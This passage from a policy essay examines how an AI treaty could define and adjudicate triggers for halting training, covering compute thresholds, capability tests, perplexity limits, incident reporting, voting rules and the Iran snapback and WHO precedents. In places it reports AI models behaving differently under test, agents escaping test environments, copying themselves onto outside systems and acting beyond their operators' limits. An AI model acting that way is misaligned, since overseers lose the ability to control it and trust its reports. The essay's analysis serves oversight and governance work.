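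Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train today, and a treaty sets its threshold there. Scher and colleagues cite a past threefold gain in training efficiency each year. At that rate, a developer two years later could train an equally dangerous model with only 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is far below the threshold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | After three years |
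|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 5 times | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 10 times | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> |

A threefold gain a year is a reasonable reading of the older evidence. A 2024 study of language models built between 2012 and 2023 found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a plausible range of about 1.8 to 5.3. The research group Epoch AI now estimates the gain by comparing the trend in models' abilities with the compute used to train them, and working out how much of the improvement the extra compute explains.

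The current rate may well be higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. Drafters should probably treat three as a minimum.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that many recent gains came from better algorithms and that a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold would miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for large developers.

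The sample clause would have failed this test because it requires joint testing only above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The institutes would never have examined most of those Claude models, and a halt would have let similar training runs continue.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum user called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because clusters too small for anyone to watch may soon be enough to build something dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may still have used more than 10<sup>26</sup>.

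David Sacks, a former Trump administration AI adviser, objects to a threshold as low as 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which he says is about a hundredth of the compute associated with leading models. He says this threshold could burden smaller developers and so help the richest labs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks and McCandlish could both be right. If the largest models take 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and some very capable ones take less than a tenth of that, a high threshold misses dangerous models and a low one covers many harmless ones.

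Regular revision helps, but it has to be frequent. The compute-cap treaty would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. With efficiency tripling yearly, the threshold would be three times too high just before each annual meeting. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, much more often than governments usually renegotiate agreements.

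### What a capability test can prove

Testing a model directly avoids some of this guesswork. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one demanding method. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the model helps.

Luca Righetti finds a failed test more informative than a passed one because a simulation usually leaves out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, such as getting materials without anyone noticing. Novices who fail the simulation would very probably fail at a real attack too, but those who succeed might still be unable to carry one out.

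A failed test is reassuring only if the testers got the model's best work. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

Tests that models fail are also getting harder to find. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk is below some upper limit. Once a model passes every available test, the company can no longer make that argument.

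A test named in a treaty would become outdated in the same way. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions published in 2020, the best language model at the time scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, no model can legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. If negotiators had written MMLU into a treaty in 2020, they would have needed to replace the test within about three years.

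Righetti recommends starting with the evidence that would persuade policymakers to stop a project and designing tests from there. One example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. This would be much more convincing than a quiz, but it could take months, and the panel in the sample clause has seven days.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a good test produces many false alarms when few models are dangerous. Suppose institutes assess 40 models, of which two are dangerous. Their test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On average, the results would be:

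| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 dangerous models | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 38 harmless models | 1.9 | 36.1 |

Slightly more than half of the alarms would be false, so a government whose lab had just failed could truthfully say that the model was more likely harmless than dangerous.

Frequent testing makes this worse. If the institutes tested a harmless model monthly for six months, and the errors were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging it at least once would be 1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%. Across 38 harmless models, they would raise about 11 false alarms in total. In practice, errors tend to recur on the same model, so fewer models would be wrongly flagged, but those models could be flagged repeatedly.

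The institutes could retest every flagged model and raise the alarm only if it fails again. If the two tests' errors were independent, the expected number of true alarms would fall to 1.62 and false ones to about 0.1, so nearly all alarms would be real. But the institutes would miss 19% of dangerous models instead of 10%, and the retest would take time. Retesting would help little if both tests shared the same flaw.

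False alarms matter less when more models are dangerous. If 20 of the 40 models were dangerous, the original test would raise 18 true alarms and one false one. False alarms are therefore most damaging in the early years of a treaty, when most models are harmless and governments are still deciding whether to keep the agreement, and some might leave after a second unnecessary halt.

### Waiting for the damage

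An incident trigger only requires officials to establish what has happened, not to predict what a model might do. Legislators have already written rules for collecting some of this evidence. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's law relies on companies to disclose evidence about risks and lets public bodies verify it.

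But a trigger that requires unmistakable harm may come too late to help. The World Bank's pandemic bonds are an example. The bank sold $320 million of them in 2017 so it could send money to poor countries soon after an outbreak. Investors earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the contract's conditions. Including related financial contracts, the scheme could pay up to $425 million.

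Before the bonds and related contracts could pay out for a coronavirus, at least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, at least 20 people had to have died in a second country, and cases in the eligible countries had to be growing fast enough. The WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, so the waiting period lasted until 24 March 2020. In early April, the firm doing the calculations found that cases in the eligible countries were still not growing fast enough. The conditions were met in mid-April, when the world had about two million confirmed cases. The bonds and related contracts then paid out $195.84 million.

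The same bonds had paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,200 people, because too few of the deaths were in a second country.

Investors got the clear conditions they wanted, which they could price and nobody could easily fake, but these conditions were slower to trigger. The calculation also used confirmed cases and deaths, so a country that did few tests would seem to have a smaller outbreak. AI incident counts would have the same weakness, because companies that monitor their agents badly would find fewer incidents to report.

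### How much research AI is doing

A trigger based on the share of research that AI does could give much more warning, but it is hard to define. AI might write almost all of a lab's code while people still choose every experiment. Officials could conclude that AI was doing 95% of the work or 30%, depending on whether they counted lines of code, finished tasks or hours saved.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify the figures.

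Outside checks would not settle every argument. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to make of it. If two teams looking at the same files inside one company can't be confident, American and Chinese officials will struggle to agree on whether AI's share has passed 50%.

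### The dispute over perplexity

The search for a simpler number led to a public disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic over perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure about the next piece of text as a person guessing a coin toss, and a lower perplexity is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, called loss. They measure it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Reinforcement learning then uses rewards to teach the model to solve problems and write code.

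On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's perplexity scores and argued that they could help labs set shared limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests using perplexity alongside other measurements to set limits that labs would promise not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone.

Perplexity is useful because it is a single number and has remained informative while many benchmarks have gone out of date, as Lorica notes. But OpenAI calculated its scores on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

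Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but gave three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns through reinforcement learning. To show how much this matters, Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the results:

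| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase similarly notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining on OpenAI's graph, although they came out almost three years apart.

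Kaplan also objects that a lab could easily evade a limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. He argues that a limit would also lead labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

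In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project give an extreme example of gaming, in which a lab trains a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would then have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one. In some cases it may be unclear whether a lab is cheating. For example, a lab could have a sound technical reason to change its tokenizer, the program that divides text into pieces, and the change would still move its perplexity score.

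Kaplan has strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had not proposed one and had himself named advances outside pretraining as a problem. Kaplan would add a measure of the finished model's overall ability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. His plan covers more of the risk, but it relies on benchmarks that become outdated and on research figures that are hard to interpret. Larsen and colleagues take the sensible middle position that a perplexity limit would be worth having as part of a larger set of rules.

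### When the debtor keeps the statistics

Argentina's GDP-linked securities are an example of a trigger measured by a party with money at stake. After defaulting in 2001, Argentina offered its creditors new bonds in 2005. The bonds came with a security that paid extra if the economy was large enough and grew faster than a set rate. The national statistics office, part of the government that owed the money, calculated the growth.

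Argentina's growth in 2013 had to exceed about 3.2% to trigger a payment. The old figures pointed to about 4.9%. In March 2014 the statistics office switched to a new series, which used 2004 instead of 1993 as its base year, and reported 3.0%. Argentina made no payment, which saved it roughly $3 billion at the time.

The revision may have been made in good faith. The International Monetary Fund had censured Argentina the year before for inaccurate data, and many economists thought the old series exaggerated growth. If they were right, Argentina had probably overpaid investors in earlier years. But some investors sued in London, arguing that Argentina had failed to adjust the payment conditions properly for the new base year. They won in 2023, more than eight years after the missed payment, and the court ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion plus interest.

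A lab that changes its tokenizer, like a statistics office that changes its base year, may have an excellent reason, but its rivals will notice which side of the trigger threshold the new number falls on. Investors can wait eight years for compensation, but a court could do little for a government that learned in 2035 that its rival should have stopped training in 2027.

### How parties could game a trigger

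Argentina's case involved one statistic and one debtor. An AI treaty would give governments and companies more opportunities to game its triggers. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet a treaty's conditions for loosening limits, regardless of what those conditions are meant to ensure, while others might try to keep the limits in place. Companies would also try to prevent the conditions for starting a halt from being met, while others might try to bring them about.

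The easiest way to game a compute trigger is to stay just under the threshold. A company planning a training run of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could stop at 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> and avoid the joint tests, and its model would be only slightly less capable. It could also move work into a stage that the treaty doesn't count. Researchers still disagree about whether compute thresholds should include post-training and the computing needed to run a finished model.

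Parties could also push for a test that their own models do badly on. Suppose Annex A to the sample clause contains 20 tasks, and a model can do ten of them, just enough to meet the trigger. If a government had persuaded negotiators to replace three of those ten with tasks the model cannot do, the model would score seven and the trigger would not be met. Testers can also change the result without changing the tasks, because the wording of the instructions can greatly affect how a model performs.

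Delay is harder to prove. A company might say its model wasn't ready, or a government might take two months to approve the foreign testers' visas. Anthropic had a respectable reason for testing its models less often, which was that rushed tests are worse, but a rival government would have trouble telling such a reason from an excuse. If a treaty required tests only before public release, a lab could also keep an untested model in-house and use it to build the next one.

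An incident is easiest to hide when nobody outside the company has seen it. If an agent briefly escaped onto a lab's own spare servers, the lab could delete the copies and call the event a software fault. Under the sample clause, reporting the incident could stop everybody's work for 180 days, so every lab in the country would have a reason to hope it stayed hidden, and even an honest engineer might hesitate to report it.

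Finally, a party could deliberately set off an alarm to slow a rival. For example, intelligence officers could steal an American model, remove its safeguards and use it to attack a hospital network. Investigators might identify the model as American long before they found out who had used it. The temptation to do this is greatest when the treaty pauses only the model involved, because the rival then stops while everyone else continues. Under a general halt, the saboteur's country would have to stop too, unless it planned to cheat.

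### Remedies and their costs

Drafters can make each of these tricks harder, though usually by giving up something else. To keep a compute threshold from going out of date, they could have it fall automatically, perhaps by two-thirds every year, unless the parties agreed on a different figure. The parties would then not need a new negotiation just to keep the treaty as strict as it was at signing. But the schedule would be a guess about future efficiency, and after a few years the threshold might cover university laboratories and small companies. Governments would need enough staff to check them, or a simple exemption for models that are plainly harmless.

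It is harder for a lab to stay under the thresholds for several indicators than for one. The parties could use compute to choose which models the institutes test, and capability tests and incidents to determine whether a duty begins. A lab could still try to stay under the compute threshold, so the institutes should be able to test a smaller model if its performance looks suspicious. The parties would have to negotiate a definition for each extra indicator. False alarms will be more common if any one indicator can start a halt, but requiring several will delay it.

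For triggers based on research activity, *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) recommends definitions that still work when companies relabel what they do. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. That would leave little to dispute, but it would also restrict safety research and outside access to models, so they propose a narrower definition that excludes some of this work, which leaves more room for legal disputes.

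A neutral body could hold the tests and keep them secret until they are used. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for measuring perplexity across companies. They would also let auditors read the training code and data, and train a model further to reveal abilities its developer had hidden. This is probably the best protection against manipulated scores, but it requires access to models and methods that both governments have been reluctant to grant.

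The rules on changing a measurement should be in the treaty from the start. If a lab adopts a new tokenizer or an institute replaces a test, the treaty could require it to report results under both the old and new methods for a year, with the old result deciding whether the trigger has been met. Argentina's creditors would have benefited from such a rule. But the rule would sometimes force the parties to rely on a measurement they knew was worse.

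The treaty needs a default rule for delayed tests. It could treat a model as having met the trigger if the developer misses a test without an agreed reason. The institutes could also choose some test dates at random, so that developers could not prepare a weaker version of the model for the visit. In return, developers would need protection against testers who failed to turn up, or who broke something and then recorded a missed test.

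Companies would be more willing to report incidents if a prompt report brought a lighter penalty than a late one. A careless company might then avoid punishment by confessing quickly, which is undesirable but better than never learning of the incident. Staff could have legal protection for reporting what their managers concealed. To discourage staged incidents, investigators could keep the affected servers offline while they review an attack, and extend the halt only if they find that other models could do the same thing. However, they might take too long to review a real attack.

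A treaty can also match its requirements to the strength of the evidence. A first alarm might trigger daily inspections and a temporary ban on expanding the training run, with a full halt only after a second test. A false alarm would then cause a lab perhaps two weeks of inconvenience rather than the loss of half a year's training. But if the alarm was real, training would have continued for those two weeks.

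## Who decides that a trigger has been met

Even if every test is accurate and nobody cheats, someone has to turn the results into a finding that binds both governments. If the finding stops a lab's training run, the lab's government may look for a reason to reject it. It could accept the test results but object that the wrong people made the decision or that they skipped a step.

### Five possible judges

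**Each state** could decide for itself. This is quick and protects sovereignty, but the government with the most to lose from a halt would be judging its own lab.

**A joint committee** of officials would give both governments a say. Such committees often work by consensus, as the council in MIRI's draft would, so any member can block a finding.

**An expert panel** would know more and have less at stake. Finke, discussing experts who would decide when to lift limits on AI, gives two reasons why governments might still reject their conclusions. The experts might worry most about rogue AI while a government worries about unemployment, or they might be more cautious than the governments collectively. A panel would meet less resistance if it had to decide a narrow question, such as whether a system completed half the tasks in an annex, than if it had to decide whether AI was too dangerous.

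**A network of AI safety institutes** already has people who can run the tests. Chatham House wants governments to give the institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis, beyond their present role as advisers. But the institutes are government bodies, so a minister could pressure their staff.

**An automatic rule** needs no vote, because the duty begins when a number passes a threshold. But somebody still has to supply the number, and somebody has to rule on complaints about it.

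The sample clause combines several of these. Two institutes report, a panel of five settles any disagreement, and a halt begins automatically if the panel does not decide within seven days.

### How the voting rule changes the result

Suppose five assessors judge independently whether a trigger has been met. Each recognises a real trigger with probability 0.8 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1. The last column shows what happens if two of the five can never vote yes because their governments won't let them.

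| Yes votes needed | Real triggers caught | False alarms | Real triggers caught if two can't vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 0.001% | 0% |
| At least three | 94% | 0.9% | 51% |
| At least two | 99% | 8% | 90% |
| Any one | Almost 100% | 41% | 99% |

Requiring all five assessors to agree would miss two-thirds of real triggers, since 0.8<sup>5</sup> is about 0.33. A majority vote would produce far fewer missed triggers and false alarms than any single assessor, provided the assessors make different mistakes. If all five rely on the same flawed report from the developer, they will tend to be wrong together, so they need separate access to the evidence.

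Political pressure does the most damage to the majority rule. If two assessors are unable to vote yes, the other three must all vote yes, and the chance of that is 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 51%. Lowering the requirement to two votes raises the chance to 90%, but it would also let two assessors under orders to vote yes stop a rival's lab at any time.

The sample clause's default stops a government from blocking a halt by keeping its scientists at home, but not by ordering them to vote no, because a no vote counts as a decision. If the government's institute also refuses to report the trigger, the other institute has to recognise it (an 80% chance) and all three remaining panellists have to agree (51%), so the clause catches only about 41% of real triggers. Drafters could reduce the problem by choosing most panellists from other countries and making the vote secret, so that a government could not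 check whether its scientists had obeyed.

The right number of votes also depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Suppose assessors consider 1,000 cases, of which 100 are real. Requiring a single yes vote instead of a majority would catch about six more real triggers but cause about 360 more false alarms, or roughly 60 for each extra trigger caught. That may be worth it if an alarm leads only to a phone call, but not if it leads to a six-month halt. If two assessors can't vote yes, the change adds only about five false alarms for each extra trigger caught. The less independent the assessors are, the stronger the case for letting a few of them raise the alarm.

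### The Iran snapback

The UN's sanctions on Iran show how a default rule works when powerful states reject the result. In 2015 Iran agreed with six countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Under its usual rules, the UN Security Council would have had to pass a resolution to bring the sanctions back if Iran broke the deal, and any of the five permanent members could have vetoed the resolution.

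Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, reversed the vote. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, set out the procedure:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of something it "believes" is a significant failure to carry out the deal.
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on whether to *keep* the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes such a resolution within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
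3. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return after the thirtieth day.

A veto would now restore the sanctions, so Russia and China could no longer protect Iran by voting no. To keep the sanctions lifted, they needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France.

Britain, France and Germany sent a notification on 28 August 2025. They said Iran had more than 40 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed (Security Council Report, *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions*, 2025). On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, 2025). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin. The UN then confirmed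 that six earlier sanctions resolutions applied again from 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September (AKP, *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran*, 2025).

Russia, China and Iran denied that any of this was valid. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, analyses their three main arguments:

- The Europeans had skipped steps. The deal sent complaints first to a joint commission and then to foreign ministers, with an advisory board after that if needed. The Europeans had started this process in 2020 but never finished it.
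- They had broken their own promises to help Iran trade after the United States left the deal in 2018, so they could not use its penalties.
- They had acted in bad faith by going ahead after Iran reached a new agreement with the IAEA on inspections.

Britain's ambassador replied that a notification was "all that is required". The wording of the resolution, taken alone, strongly supports this answer. But the deal was annexed to the resolution, and the Europeans had once criticised Iran for skipping the same steps.

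All three arguments are about who could complain and how, so better measurement of Iran's uranium would not have settled them. The same clause had already failed for this reason in 2020, when the United States tried to use it after leaving the deal and thirteen Council members rejected its notification. UN officials took no action, according to a statement by Iran's foreign minister that Iran International (2025) published. The procedure was automatic only if other governments accepted the notification that started it.

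Resolution 2231 had a fixed expiry date, 18 October 2025, but governments still disagreed about what ended that day. In *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025) declared for China, Iran and Russia that all its provisions had ended. The Europeans say that the snapback had already restored the sanctions, so the expiry did not remove them.

### Activation without compliance

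The clause worked as its drafters wanted, at least in legally activating the sanctions. Within 30 days, and against the wishes of two permanent members, the UN Secretariat was treating the sanctions as back in force. The EU and Britain took steps to implement them, according to DLA Piper's *Snapback sanctions on Iran* (2025).

Compliance has been much weaker. The United States accuses Russia of breaking the restored sanctions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 (VOA). The committee that should investigate such cases works by consensus, so Russia or China can stop it from acting or even agreeing on an agenda. It had no appointed chair, and China and Russia had apparently rejected the candidates for its panel of experts (Security Council Report, *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). In June, Liberia proposed that UN staff do the reporting temporarily (United Nations). In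 September, after the panel had gone a year without members, Russia and China vetoed an extension of its mandate (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026).

The drafters had reversed the veto for the sanctions but not for the bodies that would monitor them. Sievers and Daws noted in 2020 that the resolution did not specify who would manage the sanctions if they returned. The World Trade Organization had a similar weakness. Its members adopt trade rulings automatically unless all of them object, but they appoint appeal judges by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and the appeals body stopped working in December 2019.

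An AI treaty should therefore protect its inspectors as well as its halt. Inspectors could stay in their posts until the parties agree on successors, and their budget could continue at the previous year's level. This matters more for AI than it did for Iran, because sanctions can still hurt when only some countries apply them. If either the United States or China ignored a halt, the other would have little reason to observe it.

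### The WHO's emergency declaration

The WHO instead leaves the decision to one official. Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from a committee of experts. In 2020 this was the organisation's highest level of alert, but the measures that came with it were only recommendations.

The committee first met about COVID-19 on 22 January 2020 and could not agree on whether to make a declaration. Its chair said half the members wanted one (Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020)). The Director-General reconvened them the next day, when China had 557 confirmed cases, and they were still divided. Several thought it was too early for a declaration when there was no lower level of alert, and the committee asked for an intermediate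 level, according to WHO (2020).

On 30 January the committee agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and the Director-General declared an emergency. By then China had 7,711 confirmed cases, nearly fourteen times as many as a week earlier, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020).

According to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2023), the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the disagreement delayed the declaration by about eight days. Many governments then waited much longer, taking no concerted action until after the WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, 41 days after the declaration. The regulations at the time didn't define "pandemic". The review calls February "a lost month". It suggests that governments had not understood the threat, and that waiting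 seemed less harmful than acting while the danger was uncertain.

Other governments acted early and ignored the WHO's advice. *The adoption of international travel measures during the first year* (Grépin, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that more than 60% of the WHO's members had adopted some travel measure before the declaration. The WHO recommended against travel restrictions, but many more countries imposed them in the following weeks, and about half of its members fully closed their borders at some point that year. *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020) reports that a health official in Oman passed on the WHO's advice at a government meeting on 3 February and learned half an hour later that the country was suspending flights to and from China.

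A conditional agreement would improve on this by attaching a definite duty to the experts' finding, but that would also make their decision harder. The WHO's committee hesitated over an alarm that obliged governments to do very little. Scientists whose vote could stop every large training run for 180 days would probably hesitate longer, which is a good reason to let them vote for a milder measure first.

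### Three wordings and the 2026 incidents

A trigger's wording affects how much the judges have to argue about. The table shows how three possible triggers would apply to the 2026 incidents, in which American companies' AI agents got out of test environments and acted on outside systems.

| Trigger | Met in 2026? | What Washington could have argued | What Beijing could have argued |
|---|---|---|---|
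| Unauthorised access by an AI agent | Yes | The company had authorised the agent to attack computers in a test, and it reached the wrong ones | The owners of the outside systems had authorised nothing |
| Serious harm | Probably not | The damage was small and companies could repair it | A break-in is serious in itself, because nobody can be sure what the agent copied |
| Loss of control | Depends on the definition | The company could still shut the agent down | The agent had already acted outside the limits its operator set |

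The access trigger is the easiest to apply, since investigators can check logs and ask the computer's owner. But even a trivial break-in would meet it, and perhaps so would any password theft in which a criminal used an AI agent. A six-month halt would be absurd in those cases.

The harm trigger avoids that problem because it applies only after damage has occurred. Negotiators could set a threshold, such as $100 million in losses, but officials might need months to count the losses, and the companies affected could have reasons to exaggerate or hide them.

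Loss of control comes closest to what most people fear, and is the hardest trigger to define. If it means that an agent did something its operator had not intended, the incidents qualify, but so do many ordinary software faults. The incidents probably don't qualify under a narrower definition, which requires that nobody could stop the agent. OpenAI, for example, was able to stop training and testing its strongest models after one of its agents escaped.

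Washington would want the narrow definition here because the agents were American. If the next one were Chinese, the two governments might well exchange arguments. Drafters could limit the dispute by splitting the trigger in two:

> 1. *Alert.* A Party shall notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent run by its developer has bypassed a security control on a computer whose owner had not consented.
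> 2. *Pause.* If the agent also copies itself to such a computer, or is still running one hour after its operator orders it to stop, the Parties shall pause the training runs listed in Annex B for seven days.

The incidents would have required an alert. Investigators would have needed the companies' logs to decide whether a pause was also required, but they could have looked for specific facts instead of debating what "control" means. Limiting the clause to agents run by their developers excludes ordinary crime. It also excludes an agent that escapes from a customer's computers, so the parties might need to extend the clause later.

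### Disputes under the other two approaches

A shelf-ready draft has no trigger clause, but governments still have to agree that a crisis is serious enough to take up the draft. For a treaty between the United States and China, both must agree. If each has an 80% chance of recognising a real crisis, and they judge independently, both will recognise it only 64% of the time. There is also no deadline, so a leader who is unsure can wait, as many governments did with COVID-19 in February 2020.

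Officials could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on events that require the leaders' representatives to meet within 48 hours to consider the draft. The list of events could be fairly broad, because officials would not be promising to sign anything. A government that opposed the draft would then have to reject it at a meeting rather than avoid discussing it.

Step-by-step deals have the same problem on a smaller scale. The planned US-China channel has no public threshold for an alert, so each government can decide for itself whether to call about an incident. A government may be least willing to call when its own companies are to blame. An unnecessary call does little harm, so either side's duty officer should be able to call without asking a minister.

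Under the health regulations, a government must assess an urgent outbreak within 48 hours, then report it to the WHO within 24 hours if it meets at least two of four conditions. The conditions are that the outbreak is serious, that it is unexpected, that it risks spreading internationally, and that it risks prompting travel or trade restrictions. An AI agreement could use a similar test, based on whether an incident is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could reach the other country's networks, and whether the other side might mistake it for an attack. If at least two answers were yes, the government would have to call the other side. On the morning of the imagined escape, an official could answer yes to all four questions before anyone knew whose model it was.

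### Short pauses, deadlines and defaults

A **provisional pause** would be a milder option than a full halt. Two of the five assessors could start a seven-day pause while the others studied the evidence. Under the earlier assumptions, this rule would catch 99% of real triggers, or 90% if two assessors could not vote yes. If the assessors reviewed one harmless case a month, they would cause about one unnecessary pause a year, or a week of lost training. If any single assessor could start a pause, they would cause about five unnecessary pauses a year.

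A government could still misuse the procedure to harass a rival. A pause that applies to both countries makes this less attractive, because the accuser's labs stop too. The treaty could also suspend a party's right to request pauses for six months after, say, two of its requests had failed. This penalty might deter honest warnings, so a request should count as failed only if the assessors unanimously find that it had no basis.

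**Deadlines** stop a government from avoiding a decision by stalling. The steps that the Europeans skipped in the Iran case could have taken up to 50 days, which is too long to wait if an AI agent is copying itself. An AI treaty should also name someone to rule on procedural complaints, and keep the pause in force until that ruling. Otherwise a government could accept the evidence but carry on training while its lawyers disputed the notification.

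The **default action** is what happens when the assessors cannot agree, and its effect depends on the voting rule. If all five assessors must vote, "continue the pause if three say yes" and "continue unless three say no" are the same rule. The default matters when assessors abstain or are absent, or when ending the pause takes more than a bare majority. If ending it took four votes, two assessors under orders to vote to end the pause would need two of the other three to agree with them, and a justified pause would survive about 90% of the time. However, there would be an 8% chance at each review that honest assessors would fail to lift a mistaken pause.

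Under the sample clause, the default in favour of halting also gives a government that wants to stop its rival a reason to keep the panel from deciding. To make this harder, the parties could name substitute panel members at ratification and let the panel decide by a majority of those present.

The default also determines who has to prove what. Scholefield and colleagues cite Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's argument that developers should have to provide evidence that a model is safe, rather than officials having to prove it dangerous. Since tests cannot yet certify safety, a treaty would have to introduce this requirement gradually. Concerns from two assessors would be enough to pause for the first week. Extending the pause to 180 days would require a majority to find that the trigger had been met. The developer would have to show that it had fixed the fault before restarting that model.

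None of these rules can force a government to accept a finding it dislikes. A domestic law ordering an agency to enforce the halt would make it harder to refuse, especially if the agency had to act on the day the finding was published. Without such a law, a president could ignore the finding by doing nothing.
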